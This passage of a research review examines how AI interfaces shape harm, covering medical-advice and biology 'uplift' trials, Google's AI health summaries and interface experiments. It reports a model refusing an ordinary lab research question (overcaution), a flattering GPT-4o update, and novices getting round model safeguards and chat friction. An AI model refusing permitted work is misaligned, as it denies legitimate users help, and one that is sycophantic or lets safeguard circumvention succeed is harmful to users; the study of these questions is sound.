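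The fourth and fifth experiments, which the researchers call Studies 3 and 4, differed mainly in how people received the advice. In Study 3 they had to request it, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The table shows the groups with no money at stake. Its last column is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 28% | 40% |
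| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 92% |

The share of right answers fell by more than half. It would have stayed near 28% if people had used the model only when they had no idea of the answer, so some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also more confident. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

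The design makes the harm look as bad as possible, because the advice was nearly always wrong. If the model were usually right, answering more questions would mostly be a benefit, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent with such a model. The experiments also used film trivia, which is very different from a medical question about chest pain. Even a ten-cent incentive brought back some caution in the last two experiments.

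The rise in confidence did not appear in the medical trial. There, people using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident in their choice of care as the control group, and people using Command R+ were less so. One difference may be the presentation. The film participants saw one short answer to each question, while the patients got a conversation with several possibilities in it. In both cases people were poor at telling good suggestions from bad, but a single answer gives them less reason to hesitate. (GPT-4o users were still more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, despite having done no better.)

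People who are unsure about a medical question often call a doctor. If an AI answer even sometimes stops them from calling, a wrong answer does more harm than it would on an exam, because it can also keep someone from getting a doctor's advice.

### Health answers above the search results

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary links for many searches, so a person who types in a symptom may read a model's medical text without having decided to consult an AI. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the feature had passed two billion monthly users by July 2025. Science News reports that ChatGPT gets more than 40 million health questions a day. With AI Overviews, Google greatly increased the number of people who get medical text from a model, and that number is one factor in expected harm.

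In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into the health summaries. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could make patients more likely to die. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) lists further cases, including a summary that wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that the same search produced different summaries at different times.

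Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the summaries linked to reputable sources and that the "vast majority" were factual, Search Engine Journal reports. It also said the summaries were as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the results. Both sides could be right. The Guardian was looking for errors, so its examples show that dangerous summaries reached the public but not how common they were. Google's comparison with snippets matters because people also read bad health information before AI. But "vast majority" doesn't give an error rate either, and with two billion users even a small one would affect many people.

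Other checks give mixed results. NHS library staff who tried AI Overviews found them generally good at identifying the main themes of policy and clinical topics, according to NHS Knowledge and Library Services. A study of more than 50,000 health searches found that the summaries cited YouTube more than any medical website, as bookofjoe relates in *Study Finds Google AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Medical Sites*. This raises concern about sources, though hospitals also publish on YouTube and a citation count doesn't measure errors. The AI company Oumi tested the summaries' accuracy in October and again in February, after Google had moved the hardest questions from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi's questions were not specific to health, but the change of model means that accuracy measured in one month may not hold for the next, even when the box on the page looks the same.

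Sify reports a 2026 survey by the Canadian Medical Association in which about half the public consulted AI summaries and ChatGPT about health. People who followed the advice were five times as likely to suffer ill effects as people who didn't. This difference doesn't show that the advice caused harm, because people who are already ill have more questions and more that can go wrong.

A search summary also has less information from the user than a chatbot does, because a search is usually a few words. Even when they could write as much as they liked, more than half of the British participants whose conversations the researchers read closely left out something important. After the Guardian's report, Google removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The normal range depends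 on factors such as age and sex, which people usually leave out of that search. Google could fix this by withdrawing the summaries, without changing the model. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that summaries on cancer and mental health that experts had criticised stayed up.

The summary's position above the links probably also affects trust. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that errors appear with "the visual authority of the world's most trusted search engine". Google says the summaries tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory reports in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays those warnings down. The film experiments are the closest test of unrequested answers, which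 reduced "I don't know" responses about as much as requested ones did. But those participants had no links below the answer, whereas a searcher can scroll down to the NHS page.

Many people in the British control group used a search engine in 2024, when AI summaries were still in limited use. A control group told to search as usual today would often see an AI answer first, so the same trial would no longer compare people who use AI with people who don't.

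## Biology trials with novices

AI companies and governments worry that a model could give untrained people enough practical biology to make a dangerous virus, a much rarer but larger harm than bad medical advice. Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much better such people do at related tasks when they can ask a model. Unlike the medical trial, both trials barred their control groups from using chatbots or the AI answers above search results.

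### What an uplift trial compares

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group access to AI models and compare it with a group that has no access, ideally after assigning people to the groups at random. Participants are often novices because lack of skill is one of the main things that keep most people from making a virus.

The control group has internet access because a would-be attacker has it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 100 completes a task with no help, 20 in 100 with the internet, and 24 in 100 with the internet and a model. The success rate with the internet and the model is 24 times the rate with no help, but most of that increase comes from the internet. The model raises the rate from 20 to 24 in 100, a factor of 1.2.

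Benchmarks can't measure uplift because they test the model without a human user. Low scores could once offer some reassurance, because a model that knows less than experts probably can't replace them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the same test to an unreleased model, which outscored all of the experts. These scores don't show whether a novice could get the same answers from the model and then carry them out by hand.

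### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' experience with the laboratory work involved. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

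Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before the random assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using such models. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and work out which materials to ask for. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself.

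Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A participant had to succeed at all three to count in the main result, since a person who fails at any stage ends up without a virus. The table combines the main result with the rates for single tasks, which come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | Internet and models | Internet only |
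|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core work, as did five of the 76 without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of those with models succeeded and 63% of those without. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

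Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, without helping more of them finish.

### Why nine completions leave the answer open

If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the model group would have had the higher success rate, 6.5% to 5.3%. The model group's actual success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with model access cutting the success rate to a quarter as with it more than doubling the rate.

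Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

The few who finished also seem to have been unusually able or persistent. About nine members of the internet group produced the virus, and five of those also assembled the DNA. Since only 18% of the whole group assembled the DNA, we would expect fewer than two. The same people evidently succeeded at several tasks, so the main result depends heavily on which group a handful of them happened to be in.

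Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate averages in the warm-up, which has little to do with making a virus. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part, because it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have made students using them in a chat window four or five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

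Participants' views are consistent with AI having a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it did.

### Models alone and the novices who used them

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in a trial run entirely on computers. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They gave novices questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models could consult several and compare their answers.

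Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and novices with models a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the second group as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself rose only about three and a half times. That is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% without and 22.2% for experts working without AI. (The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question and the novices up to 90.)

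On one long virology task, novices scored no higher with the models (53.4%) than without them (58.2%). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, the result illustrates how much uplift depends on what the control group already has. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the explanation is uncertain.

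Novices with models often did worse than the models did alone:

| | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first test, a novice who simply copied the best model's answers would have scored almost twice as well as the novices did. The novices therefore failed to elicit ability that the models had. But no novice could have known in advance which model was best. Compared with an average model, as on the pathogen test, the novices did equally well.

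The medical trial found a similar gap, but its users often left out facts that the model needed. Here the benchmark questions already contained the facts, so more of the loss probably came when people had to decide what to believe. About 83% of the participants with models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may check a right answer and then reject it.

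Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, is the one case in the table where people clearly added something. It contributed only 18 questions, each attempted by one participant, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

The samples are small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered about 200 written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, and most questions went to only two people. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. Because there were so many questions, the effect on those ten people is fairly well established. It is less clear how well they represent novices in general, since there were only ten and some had already worked on testing language models.

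### Safeguards in the two trials

The models in Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous biology. The trial therefore measured how much the models help someone when no filter blocks them. The public might have got less help from the ordinary products.

Participants in the other trial used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting round them. This figure is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. It comes from software that classified participants' written comments, so it counts people who didn't mention a problem. An exam question about a failed experiment also looks much less suspicious than a request for help with a weapon, and a safeguard that lets it through may be working as its designers intended.

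The two trials probably disagree because they tested different types of task. Models are best at answering questions on a screen, but participants in the laboratory still had to carry out the work after getting a correct answer. The difference in safeguards can't explain the disagreement, because the trial without classifiers found the smaller effect.

Some safeguards have become stricter since then. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary research question about preparing clinical samples. The older Opus 5 answered it, as did four leading models whose weights anyone can download. An expert colleague of the blogger rated two of the downloadable models' answers above Opus 5's. One question is very little evidence, but it illustrates how any filter on a single product can delay a legitimate scientist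 without stopping someone with bad intentions from asking another model.

### Wrong plans in the laboratory

Many people explained Active Site's result by tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. On that view, a novice will still get a procedure wrong even if a chatbot describes it perfectly. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The paper attributes more of the result to the models' failings.

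In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this on a computer, and it needed no practical skill. Active Site recorded that 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so nearly all the failures seem to have happened at the laboratory bench.

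But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method.

| Model group, DNA task | People | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
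| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people with a workable plan succeeded (21%). In the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). The success rate was about twice as high, so the hands-on work was a smaller obstacle than it had appeared.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the model group, twice the actual figure and well above the internet group's 18%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues give the same caveat about their 41%.

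The conversations show that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones, and novices had little chance of noticing their mistakes.

### Better models need less from the user

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made. The 2025 models were also much less reliable when a prompt was badly written. This is the strongest evidence discussed so far that capability was the limit. In the medical trial, the models could usually give the right answer but users failed to get it or use it, whereas in the DNA task the models themselves were often wrong. Users would have received the same wrong plan even with a clearer layout or a friendlier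 chat window.

A skilled user makes up for a model's weaknesses by giving it the facts it needs, noticing when an answer can't be right, and asking again. The novices could do little of this. As models get better at answering vague questions and make fewer mistakes, they need less of this help, so the gap between expert and novice users should shrink. Training models to follow instructions had a similar effect in 2022.

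Benchmarks can miss this kind of progress, because two models could score the same on complete, well-worded questions but differ greatly in how much they help someone whose questions are incomplete or poorly worded.

The reanalysis compares only the advice of older and newer models, which is an important limit because good advice doesn't guarantee that a novice will finish the work. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 people failed. How much that matters for security is in dispute. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a weak protection. In the trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells with no teacher and no AI, which supports this argument because growing cells is supposed to depend on a trained eye and careful hands.

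Newer models still need help with less routine decisions. In *LabBench*, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from biology laboratories and asked each agent to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what each laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

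One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed. So elicitation still mattered in September 2026, and whoever gave the hint had to know what was important, which a novice wouldn't know. But these were open research decisions, where a laboratory's choice isn't always the only sensible one. Someone repeating a published procedure faces fewer such decisions.

### What forecasters expected

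Before the laboratory trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions for the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

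| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual rates because they expected novices to do far better than the novices did. But their medians imply that models would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With 17 virologists, their closer estimate of the multiplier could easily be chance.

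The trial changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate from before the trial, or triple the one from after it.

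They expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis. If wrong plans stopped as many people as the reanalysis suggests, and newer models no longer produce such plans, 7% looks low.

One of the trial's co-authors drew lessons from it for METR. The trial measured both what the models could do and how well people used them, so a poor result could come from weak models or from poor use of them. It may underestimate the models' effect in real use, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them well, and other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. The trial was also slow compared with the release of new models. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and the reanalysis appeared more than a year after it ended, when the models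 it had tested were long out of date.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. Finding capable people to run it was harder than funding it, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year as a check on the benchmarks. That schedule is too slow for releases a company can't undo, such as downloadable weights. METR also urges developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since filters take months to build.

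### What a different interface could add

Participants in both trials had to decide what to ask the models and what to show them. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. An app could ask users for such photographs. Hong and colleagues suggest software that guides people's prompts, and augmented reality, which could show people what to do at the bench. The popularity of YouTube makes the augmented reality idea plausible, because people evidently wanted to watch someone do the work.

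The gain might still be small. Neither the number of pictures people uploaded nor how much they used the models predicted success at growing cells. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

Tools could matter more than layout. The same model, with unchanged weights, might have caught some of the wrong plans that held back 31 participants if it had been connected to specialised analysis software. This weakens the case that capability alone was the limit, since capability depends partly on the tools a model has. However, the 2026 models handle poor prompts better, and users would benefit from that in any chat window, even one that wasn't designed to help them.

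An automated laboratory would go further by doing the physical work for the user. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. It could remove the step at which 17 of the 29 people with workable plans failed. But AutoDNA still relies on people to build it, stock it and deal with breakdowns, and it has been demonstrated only on DNA and similar molecules, not on living cells. Turner notes that its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice. The people who run such a laboratory can also refuse a request, a safeguard that is missing when someone works alone.

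Active Site supplied a working laboratory and every material the participants needed. A real attacker would have to obtain these, and a chat interface can't provide them. The trials also couldn't measure whether an easier product would lead more people to try, because the participants were paid volunteers or staff who had agreed to do the tasks. The number of people who try matters a great deal when a single success could be catastrophic, which is one argument for giving the strongest models only to approved users.

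## Experiments that vary the interface and keep the model fixed

The medical and biology trials mostly compared people who had a model with people who didn't. To measure an interface's effect, researchers have to give everyone the same model and change only what surrounds it. Several recent experiments do this or come close, using voices, delays and structured forms. They measured outcomes such as loneliness, effort and the quality of written work, so they give better evidence of how interfaces change behaviour than of how they change the risk of serious harm.

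### What random assignment can settle

When people choose their own interface, a comparison mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the interface + difference between the people who chose it

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code and the chat products had this problem. If researchers assign interfaces to users at random, the second term is zero on average, and they can calculate how far from zero it is likely to fall by chance.

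Random assignment works less well when people influence each other. Suppose X had given its image-edit button to a random half of its users. The other half would have seen the edited pictures in their feeds and could have requested their own by tagging Grok. Both halves would have joined in, so the difference between them might have been small even if the button had caused the whole surge. Researchers sometimes avoid this by randomising whole schools or villages instead of individuals, but a social network with one public feed is harder to divide into separate groups.

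It is also hard to follow people for long in a trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or a control group for three weeks. Twenty-eight dropped out, and 133 of the rest answered a survey four weeks later, so more than a quarter of the original group was missing after seven weeks. Worries about companion chatbots are mostly about people who use them for many months, but participants in a trial have a set date to stop.

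### Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the way a chatbot talks affects how lonely or dependent its users become (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

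In the first version of the results, from March 2025, people who used voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among heavy users. But those estimates adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which can mislead because that time differed between the modes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice lowers a loneliness score by 0.04 at equal minutes of use, that each extra daily minute raises it by 0.02, and that voice leads people to talk for two minutes longer each day. The total effect of voice is then −0.04 + 2 × 0.02 = 0, but the adjusted estimate would still show a benefit of 0.04.

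The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on the four outcomes, although both the model and the people behaved differently across conditions. Similarly, on public policy, changing the prompt in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiment altered the text much more than it changed people's beliefs.

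If the three modes had equal numbers, each had about 327 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive than this, while testing several outcomes makes it less sensitive. A large average effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small average effect or a large effect on a few people is still possible. If 1% of the engaging-voice group got worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the group's average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations.

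The clearest pattern in the data is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever mode they had. The researchers randomly assigned the voice but not the amount of use, so this pattern doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, or a bad month may increase both loneliness and use. The same caution applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, were more dependent on it.

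OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists further limits. Participants had to talk about set topics in a voice they had not picked, which probably made emotional attachment less likely than in ordinary use. The outcomes came mainly from questionnaires, and 28 days may be too short for well-being to change. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT in any form makes people more or less lonely. ChatGPT's text and voice modes may also run on different versions of a model. If so, comparing the two voices would isolate the effect of the interface better than comparing text with voice.

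The trial didn't vary memory or custom instructions either, though the accompanying paper describes them as a key way users shape ChatGPT to their preferences. Companion apps usually have a fixed personality and remember earlier conversations, and some send messages to draw the user back. A weak effect of voice in ChatGPT is poor evidence about a product that combines all these features.

### Character.AI closes its open-ended chat to minors

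Character.AI runs one of the best-known companion products, in which people talk to invented characters. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited their chat time, starting at two hours a day and lowering the limit as the date approached. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. Several families were suing the company at the time, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots.

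The company restricted the chat to adults. As when X restricted image requests to paying users, the number of risky conversations on the product should fall almost by definition, if the company can tell who is a minor. It is harder to know what the teenagers did next. Some will have given a false age, and others will have moved to a different companion app or a general chatbot that plays a character on request. A few may have been distressed to lose something they relied on.

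Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the affected teenagers fared. The effect of the change is also hard to estimate because every minor lost the chat by the same date, leaving no minors who kept it as a comparison group. A before-and-after comparison would compare November with the winter holidays, when young people's lives differ in many other ways. If Character.AI had removed the chat in stages, in random order, the teenagers still waiting would have served as a control group. Researchers could still compare users just under 18 with users just over it, since the two groups are alike in most respects apart from their access. They would need the company's data and users' true birth dates.

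### Friction in the chat window

A company that doesn't want to remove a feature can make it slower or more awkward to use, which designers call adding friction. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chat window on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a different kind of friction. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of the six versions, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers could therefore compare each person with themselves, which partly makes up for the small sample.

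After each paragraph, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average rating with the ordinary chatbot was 2.00.

| Condition | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.71 |
| The model replies only with questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| One sentence per reply | 1.38 |
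| The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user unlocks it again | 1.21 |
| The user drafts an answer before the model replies | 1.04 |
| The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |

People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. All six versions with added obstacles took longer and increased people's workload, and the 20-word rule more than doubled the time. All six were also slower on average than writing without any AI, so for this task the obstacles cancelled out any time the chatbot might have saved.

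The effects on memory were less uniform. When participants tried to reproduce their paragraphs later in the session, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for those written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. The version that only asked questions raised the score by 0.40 over the ordinary chatbot. Drafting an answer first was the one obstacle that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had already written a draft could then adopt the model's finished prose without reading it closely, though they caution that the versions differed in several ways.

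Some participants got around the obstacles. One padded short prompts with long strings of repeated letters, and another reached the required word count by pasting in the model's earlier replies. As paid volunteers writing about ordinary topics, they had little reason to do this, and much less than someone who wants help with a crime.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about friction as a safeguard, because participants had to finish every paragraph. Friction would be most likely to reduce misuse by making people abandon the task partway, as it probably did on X before the button existed, and the study can't measure that effect. The researchers also didn't check whether people noticed more of the model's mistakes, because they chose topics that required no factual knowledge. Remembering one's own paragraph better is only indirect evidence of reading more carefully.

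Participants disagreed about which obstacles helped, often because they wanted different things. One who already knew what to argue found the constant questions frustrating and wanted supporting facts. Several asked for modes they could turn on and off. ChatGPT's Study Mode, available since July 2025, works this way and leads users through problems step by step. An optional obstacle may suit a student who wants to learn, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because the person it should stop can turn it off.

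### Chatbots and more structured tools

Factory managers usually get their data from a dashboard of charts and filters. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Both drew on the same year of invented machine records. Software assigned people largely at random while keeping the groups similar in data skills and familiarity with each kind of tool. Everyone did three tasks, each harder than the last, and the table shows the average share of the available marks.

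| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% |

Only the difference on the easiest task was larger than chance could readily explain. On the hardest task, the dashboard was slightly ahead, but the 95% interval ran from a 9-point lead for the dashboard to a 3-point lead for the chatbot. Across all three tasks, the two tools were about equally accurate. People found the chatbot less tiring throughout, but that advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest, probably because many figures are easier to compare when they stay on the screen than when they are spread over several replies.

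The result suggests that how easy an interface feels is a poor basis for judging it. On the hardest task, people with the chatbot reported less mental effort but earned fewer than half the marks. They didn't seem to trust the chatbot too much, however, since they were no more willing than dashboard users to act on the tool's output alone.

The dashboard contained no AI, so the experiment compares a model with a conventional tool rather than two interfaces to the same model. Task order was also fixed, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change between tasks. The analysis excluded 100 of the 234 people who entered the main study because they had withdrawn, run out of time, failed attention checks, ignored instructions or had technical trouble. These exclusions may have made the two groups less comparable.

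Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, come closer to the question because three of their four groups used AI, each in a different way. They randomly assigned 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from a file of 15 documents. One group had only the documents and a notepad, and another also had an open chat box. The other two had a framework from a manual for professional negotiators, with spaces for the interests behind each side's stated position and for what an organisation can't concede. One of these groups got a framework the AI had already filled in, and the other got an empty one that filled up as the person talked to the model.

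People with any form of AI prepared more thoroughly than people without it, and those with a framework covered more than those with only the chat box. Some chat box users pasted in a passage without asking for anything, which suggests that they didn't know what to request. People in the medical trial had a similar difficulty. Preparation was about equally thorough with either framework, but people who built theirs up gradually asked for a wider range of analysis and reported less effort than people who were given the whole framework at once.

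Participants with the frameworks covered several kinds of fact and several aspects of a possible deal better, but covered the deal's risks no better. Ma and colleagues observe that the gains matched what the framework represented. Requests to check or challenge the AI's analysis were also rare. A form that reminds people of some things can make them less likely to think of others, and in a safety setting, something they miss might hurt someone.

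The task is professional work, but the participants came from a general online panel. They could keep their notes and transcripts while they answered the final questions, so someone who had received a complete analysis could score well by copying from it without understanding it. Because the case and the frameworks both drew on the same negotiators' manual, the scoring may also have favoured people who had the manual's headings in front of them.

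### Which effects are established

The best-supported effect is that structure around a model changes how much people get out of it. This effect appeared in the negotiation experiment, which had 800 people, and in Google's symptom study, where a few lines of instructions made the model lead the interview. Both studies used random assignment, on very different tasks. It's also fairly safe to say that friction adds time and effort, since all six obstacles did, but a study of 24 people writing short paragraphs can't show how much it would add in ordinary use.

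An engaging voice appears to have little or no effect on average well-being over four weeks. A chatbot's overall lead in accuracy over a dashboard is also small and could be due to chance. These results count against any general claim that a more humanlike or more convenient interface is more dangerous.

None of the experiments was large enough to provide much evidence about serious harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of planning suicide. At that rate, the voice trial, with 327 people in each mode, would include on average about one such person for every two groups. A trial would need roughly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that share, and many more to detect a 20% increase.

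Only the companies have that many users. They already compare versions of their products with real users, but a test that measures only whether people like a new version can miss harm, as the limited user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did. It would be unethical for a company to assign people to an interface that it expected to endanger them, but it could introduce a protective change, such as a daily limit or a reminder to take a break, to a random half of its users first and count crises in both halves.

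Deliberate attacks are even harder to study this way, because researchers can't recruit would-be attackers and assign them to interfaces. For fraud or weapons, they have to rely on substitutes such as the biology novices.

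## OpenClaw and the move from chat to action

In the experiments on voices, friction and forms, the model could only produce an answer, and a person decided what to do with it. OpenClaw, a free program that spread in early 2026, connects existing models to people's messages, files and accounts, so a person no longer makes many of those decisions.

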